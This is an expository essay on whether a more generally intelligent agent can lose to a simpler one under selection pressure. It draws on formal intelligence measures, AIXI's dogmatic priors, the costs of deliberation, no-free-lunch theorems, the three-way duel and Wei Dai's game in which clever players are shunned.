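# Can general intelligence and success at tasks come apart under selection pressure?

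## What do general intelligence, success and selection pressure mean?

General intelligence, in a sense common in AI research, is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. An agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a rat or a program. The more intelligent of two agents often does better at a given task, and a process that keeps the best performers often keeps the most intelligent. But a simpler agent sometimes does better in the one environment where the two compete, and it may then survive in place of the more intelligent one.

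In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world. Kasparov could also hold a conversation and learn a new game, while Deep Blue could only play chess. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Kasparov was more generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, yet he lost. A committee choosing one of them as a chess player, based on that match alone, would have chosen Deep Blue.

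Success means how well an agent does in one environment, by whatever measure determines whether it survives or is copied. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions and determines its payoff, including other agents. Deep Blue's environment was the board, the rules and Kasparov. Selection pressure is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others according to how they perform. Examples include a tournament that drops the losers and a winter that kills the slower foragers.

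### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned the verbal definition of general intelligence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, $\mu$, is a second rule, which takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward for agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The sum $\sum$ runs over every environment in $E$,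 and the total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based this one on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. No program can compute $K$ in general, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot be used as a test of it.

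Deep Blue scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is a complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that would lose every game of chess to it. This learner keeps a table of how much reward followed each action, picks the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter consider this ranking sensible because the measure is meant to capture breadth.

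The weights have drawn the most criticism. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that performance in the rest almost completely determines an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more damaging criticism is that the weights depend on the choice of reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor among simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), however, Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference computer puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They acknowledged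 that the machines in their proofs are contrived, but they knew of no agreed way to pick out the natural ones. Which of two agents is more intelligent therefore depends partly on how much weight one chooses to give each environment.

### Other definitions give other answers

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at particular tasks is not enough to measure intelligence by, because it also reflects built-in knowledge and practice. For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly this much to the score:

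$$\text{value} \times \text{expected}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest program that does best in training would have to change to handle the test. Priors are the part of the solution the system started with, and experience is the relevant new information it then took in. Value is the importance people attach to the task. The score is the average over all the tasks in the range.

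The denominator, which counts built-in knowledge and practice, matters most here. Chollet points out that developers can raise a system's skill by adding either one, without making it better at learning. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

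This definition almost guarantees that intelligence and success can diverge. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge, and one learns twice as fast but has had a tenth of the practice. The faster learner is more intelligent, but it may well lose a contest between them. Chollet still sees value in contests, because skill at a task is the right thing to measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system.

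Another view is that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue for this in *Extended Intelligence*, where they define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. One reaches a Manhattan museum, though slowly, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Another carries a notebook and gets to his destination more reliably. The third has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander. They argue that the ability to navigate belongs to each man and his surroundings together. On their view, calling an agent intelligent without naming a context is shorthand for saying that it does well in the context to which it has adapted. If they are right, nobody can properly say that the more intelligent of two agents did worse in a new environment, because intelligence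 does not carry over from one environment to another.

One worry about this view is that it leaves nothing to compare, since even a man with a notebook is in a different context in the morning than in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply that some features of a context can vary without making it a new context, much as the x and y of a straight line vary while its slope stays fixed. They decline to say which features these are. That weakens the view a good deal, because if most features can vary freely, we can again compare agents over a wide range of conditions, which amounts to measuring general intelligence. The view is still a useful reminder that performance always belongs to an agent and an environment together, as in Legg and Hutter's $V_\mu^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is the environment.

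Some definitions, by contrast, tie intelligence to survival. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Anastasi, who defined intelligence as the combination of abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". By this definition, an agent that fails in its own culture because it lacks ability cannot count as intelligent there. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a related formal scheme. It starts with a population of mostly very simple agents, replaces agents with a probability that depends on their past rewards, and repeats this over many generations. Social intelligence is then the ability to do well among the resulting agents. Selection produces the agents against which intelligence is measured, which leaves much less room for intelligence and success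 under selection to diverge.

Whether general intelligence and success can diverge depends partly on how the terms are defined. Chollet's definition easily allows it, Anastasi's comes close to ruling it out, and on Barack and Jaegle's view the comparison is ill-posed. Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, without their disputed weights, treats the two as distinct quantities and leaves their relation as an empirical question.

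### Why a higher average guarantees nothing in one environment

Leike and Hutter also proved that, whatever the weights, every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents act differently after the same history, an environment can replay that history, then give full reward forever if the agent does what the first agent would do, and no reward forever otherwise. The first agent does better in that environment, and the second does better in one built the same way around its own action. The result applies even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined some years before the measure, and that has the highest possible universal intelligence when AIXI and the measure use the same reference computer.

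The environments in the proof are artificial, but the same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Suppose there are two environments, A and B, and two agents, a generalist that does at least fairly well in many environments and a specialist that does well in few.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

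The generalist has the higher average score, so over this small range it is the more intelligent agent. Selection in A alone would still keep the specialist and eliminate the generalist. If a fraction $p$ of cases come from A and the rest from B, the specialist's expected score is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, which exceeds the generalist's 0.7 only when $p$ is above 0.75.

The plain average gives A and B equal weight, while selection weights each environment by how often it occurs. When the two sets of weights differ enough, the generalist loses, even if its intelligence was measured correctly.

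### What selection requires

Biologists often summarize natural selection as a short list of conditions. Richard Lewontin's version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, has three. Members of a population must vary, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. None of these conditions refers to genes. Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that such summaries also serve people who want to extend evolutionary ideas to new domains such as cultural change. The general requirements are variation, inheritance and differences in copying. Training, testing and the market can each meet them for AI systems, though by different mechanisms. When a process only keeps one agent and discards another, the inheritance requirement is met automatically, because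 a program stays the same unless someone alters it.

The third condition is met only if the trait itself causes the difference in the number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that variants may leave different numbers of offspring by accident, in which case the process may be drift and not selection.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which intelligence can lead to failure. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. No player knows that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A bright player soon learns to say yes every time, and so is shot. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no in that round and live, which Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the action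 most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if that action sometimes fails.

That seems right for a single game. But suppose the same questioner plays against thousands of new players, and the survivors' children play as their parents did. Players who answer at random survive the thirteenth round half the time and the bright ones never do, so the random players replace them. The bright players reason just as well as before, but their way of playing now regularly causes their deaths.

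Game theorists describe this kind of takeover with the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, and $f_i$ is that type's payoff, which stands for its fitness, the expected rate at which it leaves copies or offspring. $\bar{f}$ is the population's average payoff, weighted by each type's share. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. A type's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average, and shrinks when that difference is negative. According to *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), Taylor and Jonker introduced the model, and Schuster and Sigmund later named it the replicator dynamic.

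In this model, the specialist's payoff in environment A is 0.2 higher than the generalist's, so the ratio of specialists to generalists grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2. If specialists start as 1% of the population, they pass 50% after about 23 units of time and 99% after about 46. If A and B come up equally often, the generalist's average payoff is higher by 0.2, and the ratio of generalists to specialists grows at that same rate.

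The equation has no term for intelligence or for the payoffs a type would have received in environments that never occurred. An ability affects the outcome only through the payoffs it brings where selection takes place. The equation also cannot introduce a type that is missing at the start, because a share of zero stays at zero, so a generalist that would have beaten every other type has no effect if nobody has built it. When other agents are part of the environment, $f_i$ can depend on which other agents are present, so a type that wins in one population may lose in another.

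### Whether they can separate, and how often they do

Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents whose behaviour differs, there is an environment in which the less generally intelligent one is more successful. This shows that such cases are logically possible. How often they occur in practice is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle, because an environment constructed to defeat a particular agent may be one we would never expect it to meet.

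The example suggests checking how heavily selection relies on a few environments, since the specialist needed more than three quarters of all cases to come from A. It also suggests checking how closely performance in one environment tracks performance in others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and called the common element the general factor, or *g*. If such a factor is strong, an agent that scores 0.9 in A will seldom score 0.1 in B, so selection in A alone will usually favour agents that are good at B too. The factor may or may not be strong in the scores of AI models, and if it is weak, an agent's selection in A is little evidence of how well it will do in B.

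## Can a more intelligent agent do worse than a less intelligent one when it acts alone?

An agent acts alone when nothing in its environment adapts to it. A hiker choosing a path and a program searching a database both act alone in this sense. One argument is that a more intelligent agent can never do worse than a less intelligent one in such cases, because it could always copy the less intelligent one.

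### The imitation argument

The argument has five steps.

1. The more intelligent agent can do anything that the simpler agent can do.
2. Its list of options therefore includes all of the simpler agent's options, and perhaps others.
3. Adding options to a list never lowers the value of the best option on it.
4. The more intelligent agent takes the best option on its list.
5. It therefore does at least as well as the simpler agent.

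In symbols, let $S$ be the set of policies (complete rules for acting) open to the simpler agent, $G$ the set open to the more intelligent one, and $V(\pi)$ the expected success of policy $\pi$. Then

$$S \subseteq G \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in G} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in S} V(\pi)$$

Decision theory has a similar result, called Good's principle, which holds that a rational agent should never turn down free information before making a decision. The statistician I. J. Good formalized it in 1967. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, so a blind guess wins half the time. If a free hint is right 70% of the time, an agent that follows it wins 70% of the time. If the hint is worthless, the agent can ignore it and still win half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* says that the principle holds under narrower conditions than people first believed.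 It fails in some interactions with other agents, and it can fail for an agent whose uncertainty is too vague to express as a single probability.

Step 3 of the imitation argument is a mathematical truth, and step 1 is usually reasonable. The weak point is step 4. An agent can count on taking its best option only under four assumptions:

- Thinking is free.
- The agent knows enough about its environment to tell which option is best.
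- The agent's aim matches the measure of success.
- The environment does not react to what kind of agent it is.

The last two can fail badly, for instance when training rewards the wrong thing or when people refuse to deal with someone they know is clever. But even an agent that has the right aim and acts alone can do worse than a simpler one if thinking takes too much time or energy, or if it misjudges its environment.

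### Bad choices and bad luck

The argument is about expected success, so a single defeat does not refute it. Suppose one agent picks a gamble that pays a prize with probability 0.6, and another picks an independent gamble that pays the same prize with probability 0.4. In a single round, the second agent will do better by luck 16% of the time. Over a hundred rounds, it will win more prizes than the first less than 1% of the time.

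For the purposes of selection, a bad choice is one with lower expected success than some available alternative, given how the environment really behaves. An agent can make a bad choice without any error of reasoning, as the bright players did when they said yes in the thirteenth round of Legg and Hutter's game. Good's principle doesn't rule this out, because it is about free information helping on average by the agent's own probabilities, whereas selection depends on how often things actually happen.

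### When thinking costs more than it gains

Suppose an agent that acts at once on a rule of thumb scores 0.6. A second agent deliberates and finds an action that would score 0.8 if taken without delay. But a deadline passes while it deliberates, which lowers its score by 0.3. The second agent ends up with 0.5, less than the first, even though it correctly identified the better action. Deliberating would have led to a higher score than the rule of thumb if the delay had lowered the score by less than 0.2.

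*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) presents a decision theory in which an agent chooses an algorithm instead of an action, and its payoff depends on both the algorithm's answer and the resources the algorithm uses. In one example, the agent must determine whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. It earns 10 for a correct answer and 1 for saying "pass", and loses 10 if the algorithm runs for more than about a million steps. An algorithm that always finds the right answer but exceeds that limit therefore earns 0, while one that passes immediately earns 1.

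The same reasoning applies to evidence. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and loses points for each signal it reads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1 point, each signal is right 70% of the time, and reading one loses 0.1 points. An agent that reads one signal expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 points. An agent that reads three and goes with the majority is right 78% of the time but expects only 0.48 points, less than the 0.5 it would expect from guessing blindly. This penalty also means that two people with slightly different starting views can be given the same evidence and rationally reach opposite conclusions, because each stops reading once sufficiently convinced.

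Good's principle does not account for the effort of computation, because it assumes that agents already know everything that follows from their information. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a secret is locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits cuts the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, but it has no value by the standard calculation because those digits reveal nothing about the secret itself.

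In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish several senses in which an agent can be rational. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. In chess, they note, that might take $10^{50}$ times too long. They prefer bounded optimality, where an agent's program does as well as any program that the same machine could run in the same environment. A crude program can be bounded optimal if every more thorough program that fits on the machine answers too late.

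*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly in six types of video game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. It compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps and took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a much narrower model that scores a list of possible actions and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused for each response, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The tasks, instructions and legal actions were the same. In one recorded game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds but a reply took 824, so a left turn that was safe when the model saw the board was fatal by the time the snake made it.

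Speed alone did not decide the results, though. Another model replied faster than Jev but scored only 1.65, and the highest-scoring model, at 16.62, was slower than Jev. The larger model's reasoning was also still useful outside live play. Pan and colleagues let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. With these instructions, Jev's average score rose to 24.19.

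Other work suggests that the handicap is partly temporary. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6, a model with strong reasoning, did very well in real-time play when it ran on highly optimized infrastructure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes the handicap to training in environments that wait for the agent, and proposes training under gradually increasing time pressure. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), which tested only DeepSeek models, a system that ran quick reactions and slow planning in parallel beat all the alternatives tested, and its advantage grew as the time limit got shorter. Faster hardware and better training can reduce the delay caused by reasoning but not eliminate it, so a short enough deadline would still favour the quicker agent.

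### No free lunch

Even an agent with unlimited time has to know something about its environment to choose well. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result on this point, the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns search algorithms, which look for high values among a finite set of points. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to the points, every algorithm that never looks at the same point twice does equally well:

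$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is a function that assigns a value to each point, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two algorithms, and $d_m$ is the sequence of values an algorithm gets by evaluating $f$ at $m$ points. $P$ is the probability of getting that sequence.

Three boxes in a row, A, B and C, are enough to show this. Each box contains either a coin (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and keeps what it finds. The fixed searcher always opens A and B. The adaptive searcher opens A first. If it finds a coin, it opens B, the box next to A. Otherwise it opens C, at the far end.

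| Contents of A, B, C | Fixed searcher | Adaptive searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The adaptive searcher uses what it learns, but this gives it no advantage over all eight arrangements, because its gain when the only coin is in C is cancelled by its loss when the only coin is in B.

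The usual reply is that real environments are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Suppose coins tend to lie together, so that the arrangements 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur. Over the remaining six, the adaptive searcher collects 7 coins and the fixed searcher 6. The adaptive searcher does better because it searches as if neighbouring boxes are alike, which is correct here. Over only the two excluded arrangements, the fixed searcher would collect 2 coins and the adaptive searcher 1.

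*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that all algorithms do equally well on average over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed if shuffling a function's values among the points always produces a function in the set. The six clustered arrangements fail this test, because moving the coin in 0, 0, 1 to the middle gives an excluded arrangement. Closed sets are unusual. Of the 255 non-empty sets that the eight arrangements can form, only 15 are closed.

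McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that many researchers still misunderstand the No Free Lunch theorems, and collects arguments that they have no real-world implications. The theorems show that a searcher can outperform others only by making assumptions that suit its environment, not that intelligence is useless in practice. A simpler agent may have better assumptions built in. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, makes this point with a system that recognizes which of several environments it is in and applies a stored optimal solution. It outperforms a system that has to search for solutions, although only the searcher could cope with something new. The searcher could physically carry out the stored solution, but it does not yet know that it should.

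### An ideal learner with bad starting beliefs

Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can fail to correct bad assumptions. AIXI starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every computable environment. It updates the weights as evidence comes in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The choice of reference computer determines the prior.

Their "dogmatic prior" works as follows. Pick any computable routine, however poor. Then imagine a punishing world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine, and gives no reward ever again once it departs from it. Give this world a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and give an ordinary mixture of all environments the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so

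$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent starts 99% sure that it lives in the punishing world. While it follows the routine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so what it observes never changes that belief. It keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to yield a reward above 0.01, even if something much better is available.

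Leike and Hutter apply this to a task where the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. If the routine gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and averages 1/3 per bit, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. AIXI calculates correctly and learns to predict accurately what its routine will earn, but it never finds out what would happen if it did something else. A system that only predicts does not have this problem, because using a different reference computer adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts also controls which evidence it sees. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would also avoid the problem, because no threat about later rewards could affect its choices.

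*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action. AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on computation time and program length.

Exploring more helps an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be harmful or fatal. One exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss eventually approaches the best achievable reward on average, but only by trying actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet that standard by entering a trap, because little reward is available there and the best policy is easy to find.

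No single ranking of intelligence is objective, because scores depend on the choice of reference computer. That choice can give even an idle agent close to the maximum score, and it can also give AIXI close to the minimum. Suppose almost all the weight falls on an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

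Requiring each computer to be able to imitate an ordinary one with only a short extra program would not rule out the dogmatic computer, which needs at most 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. One could also require that the ordinary computer be able to imitate the dogmatic one with a short program, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the ordinary computer. Even so, it is fair to call one agent more intelligent than another if it does better under every weighting that anyone has a reason to use.

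### Simple rules and small samples

Bad luck with a prior is an extreme case. A much more ordinary form of ignorance is having too little data, and here simple methods have a good record. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain why with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

The same method can make different predictions when it is fitted to different samples of the same size. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of those predictions, and variance is how much they differ. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible method can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also matches chance patterns in its particular sample, which raises its variance.

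Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of $10/n$ after $n$ observations, while a flexible one has no bias and a variance of $50/n$. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, the simple rule's error after 10 observations is 2 and the flexible rule's is 5. The errors are equal after 40 observations, and after 100 the simple rule's is 1.1 and the flexible rule's is 0.5.

Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate the effect with temperatures at a fictional location. The true yearly pattern is a cubic curve, and each method learns from 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve predicts better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true pattern.

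They also report a 1999 comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein across 20 data sets. The task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression estimated the best weight for each clue, while tallying gave every clue the same weight. Take-the-best went through the clues in order of reliability and used the first one that separated the two options to decide. Each method learned from half the data and made predictions for the other half. Regression best fitted the half it learned from, but on average both simple rules predicted the new data more accurately. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

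Simple rules do not always win. When Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the clues were unrelated to each other, take-the-best lost to a more thorough version of itself, even though take-the-best had no bias there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 comparison in which almost every common data set had a simple rule that did well on it, but no single simple rule did well on all of them, so the hard part is knowing which one to use.

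### Would a better reasoner know when to keep it simple?

An intelligent agent can know both regression and tallying, notice that it has little data, and choose tallying. Statisticians make such choices by holding back part of their data and checking which method predicts it best. A Bayesian can do something similar by starting with a prior that favours simple patterns, which adds bias on purpose. So when tallying beats regression, that is weak evidence that a less intelligent agent would beat a more intelligent one. The same goes for deadlines, since a sensible agent should notice that time is short and stop deliberating.

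The reply fails when the agent has too little information to make that choice. Suppose one rule is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and an agent tests each on ten new cases. The worse rule will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. An agent with only the better rule never makes this mistake. The reply also fails if the agent has something like a dogmatic prior, which leads it to believe that even testing an alternative would be disastrous.

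Sometimes an agent may be unable to stop thinking. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers putted better when they had only three seconds than when they had as long as they wanted, but novices did not. If the experts could have chosen to putt without deliberating, extra time should not have hurt them. In such cases, even step 1 of the imitation argument is doubtful.

Finally, deciding how to decide takes time too. Russell and Subramanian observe that the problem of choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. The deadline example shows what this can cost. Suppose a third agent first checks whether there is a deadline, at a cost of 0.05, and then either acts at once or deliberates. It earns 0.55 when there is a deadline and 0.75 when there is not. If deadlines occur in a fraction $q$ of cases, the average payoffs are:

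| Agent | Average payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliberates | $0.8 - 0.3q$ | $q$ is below 0.5 |
| Checks first | $0.75 - 0.2q$ | $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Always acts at once | $0.6$ | $q$ is above 0.75 |

When more than three quarters of cases have a deadline, the agent that never checks for one does best. The agent that checks makes the right decision every time but still scores lower, because each check reduces its score and the result is nearly always the same. It could avoid this loss by always acting at once, but it would first have to learn how common deadlines are. Selection can produce the same habit in an agent that has never considered how common they are.

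## When does greater intelligence hurt an agent in dealings with others?

The imitation argument relied on the assumption that the environment does not react to what kind of agent it faces. But other agents often choose their targets, partners and threats partly by what they think an opponent can do, so an ability that would help an agent acting alone can badly hurt it when it deals with others.

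### The three-way duel

The effect is easiest to see in a shooting puzzle, though the puzzle concerns ability in general, not intelligence. Red, Black and Gray take turns firing, in that order, until only one survives. Red hits the target 1/3 of the time, Black 2/3 and Gray every time. Red should miss on purpose, according to the solution from David Silverman's 1971 book *Your Move*, given in Futility Closet (2010).

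If Red hits Black, Gray kills Red with the next shot. If Red hits Gray, Black has the first shot in a duel with Red and wins it 6 times in 7. But if Red fires into the air, Black has to shoot at Gray, who would otherwise kill Black. Black hits with probability 2/3, and Red then has the first shot in a duel with Black, which Red wins with probability 3/7. If Black misses, Gray kills Black, and Red has one shot at Gray. The chances of survival are:

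$$\text{Red: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{25}{63}\approx 40\% \qquad \text{Black: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}=\tfrac{8}{21}\approx 38\% \qquad \text{Gray: } \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{2}{9}\approx 22\%$$

The best shot fares worst, because nobody has a reason to fire at Red while a more dangerous opponent is alive.

Red benefits from going first, but the weakest player can have the best chance of survival even without that advantage. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analysed a version in which chance decides who fires next. With hit rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, each player does best by aiming at the stronger opponent, and their survival chances are 29%, 35% and 36%, respectively. The best shot loses its lead only because the others target it deliberately. If all the players picked targets at random, their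 survival chances would be proportional to their hit rates, at 43%, 35% and 22%.

Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, modeled how natural selection acts on such players when they fight in random groups of three. Suppose everyone has hit rate $a$ except one weaker mutant with hit rate $b$. The two strong players in the mutant's group fire at each other first, so the mutant only has to beat the survivor, which it does with probability $b/(a+b)$. Players in groups without a mutant each win 1/3 of the time. The weaker type therefore spreads whenever $b$ is more than half of $a$, and only the weakest type is stable unless the differences in skill are extreme.

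Archetti found this disturbing, since it would stop competitive ability from improving gradually, and showed that the result depends on every fight having three sides. When the three types have hit rates of 100%, 90% and 80%, the strongest takes over if fewer than about 16% of fights are three-way and the rest are duels. The weakest takes over only if more than about 32% are three-way. In between, either the middle type wins or the three rise and fall in cycles.

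The result for any single trio may not hold across a wider range of players. Amengual and Toral considered a league in which players of every skill level meet in every possible group of three. The best shots win the most contests overall when chance decides who fires next, but players with a hit rate of about 55% win the most when the weakest always fires first.

### Wei Dai's game

The reasoning from the duel also applies to intelligence if others treat intelligence as a threat. In 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai wondered why people are not much cleverer, given how much human intelligence varies, and described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which clever players can end up worse off. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoff to "you".

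| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −10 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Players in a large population are paired at random in every round, and the game never ends. If everyone can see the results, a simple convention keeps people cooperating. All players start out "good", and anyone who defects against a good player becomes "bad". Players cooperate with good players and defect against bad ones.

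Now suppose that half the results, apparently at random, stay unpublished. A player who defects against a good partner gains 1 immediately but has a 50% chance of losing 2 in every later round. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a player gives to each round relative to the one before. The expected loss is then

$$0.5 \times 2 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is greater than 1 when $\delta$ is above 0.5. Reasonably patient players therefore keep cooperating, and everyone averages 2 per round.

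Finally, suppose that the selection of unpublished results only looks random, that some "smart" players can see the pattern, and that everyone knows who they are. A smart player has nothing to lose by defecting when nobody else will hear of it. A normal player who cooperates with a smart one can therefore expect

$$0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times(-10) = -4$$

The normal player would gain 10 by defecting in the unpublished rounds and 1 in the published ones, or 5.5 on average. It would lose at most $\delta/(1-\delta)$ from the damage to its reputation. The convention therefore works without smart players but breaks down with them for any $\delta$ between 0.5 and about 0.85. An alternative convention counts all smart players as bad from the start, so nobody loses standing by defecting against them. Dai noted that normal players would gain by switching to this convention together, even when the old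 one could survive.

If smart players make up 10% of the population, the average payoffs per round are:

| Convention | Smart players | Normal players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts good | 2.35 | 1.4 |
| Smart players start bad | 0.1 | 1.8 |

In the first row, smart players benefit greatly from their ability. In the second row, they get nothing from the 90% of partners who shun them. If smart players cooperate with each other only in published rounds, they average 1 with the remaining 10%, or 0.1 overall. Normal players get 2 from each other and nothing from smart players, for an overall average of 1.8.

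If selection then copies players in proportion to their payoffs, shunning eliminates smart players when they are rare. They do better than normal players only if they make up more than two thirds of the population, because they then mostly meet each other.

### Would smart players really lose?

One reply is that intelligence hurts a player only when others know about it. A player who could secretly see the pattern would do better than anyone else, so we should expect people to hide their intelligence. Dai answered that our ancestors lived in small tribes with a lot of gossip, so hiding intelligence would have meant acting dumb nearly all the time and losing most of its benefits. A critic objected that people could act dumb in public and still use their intelligence in private.

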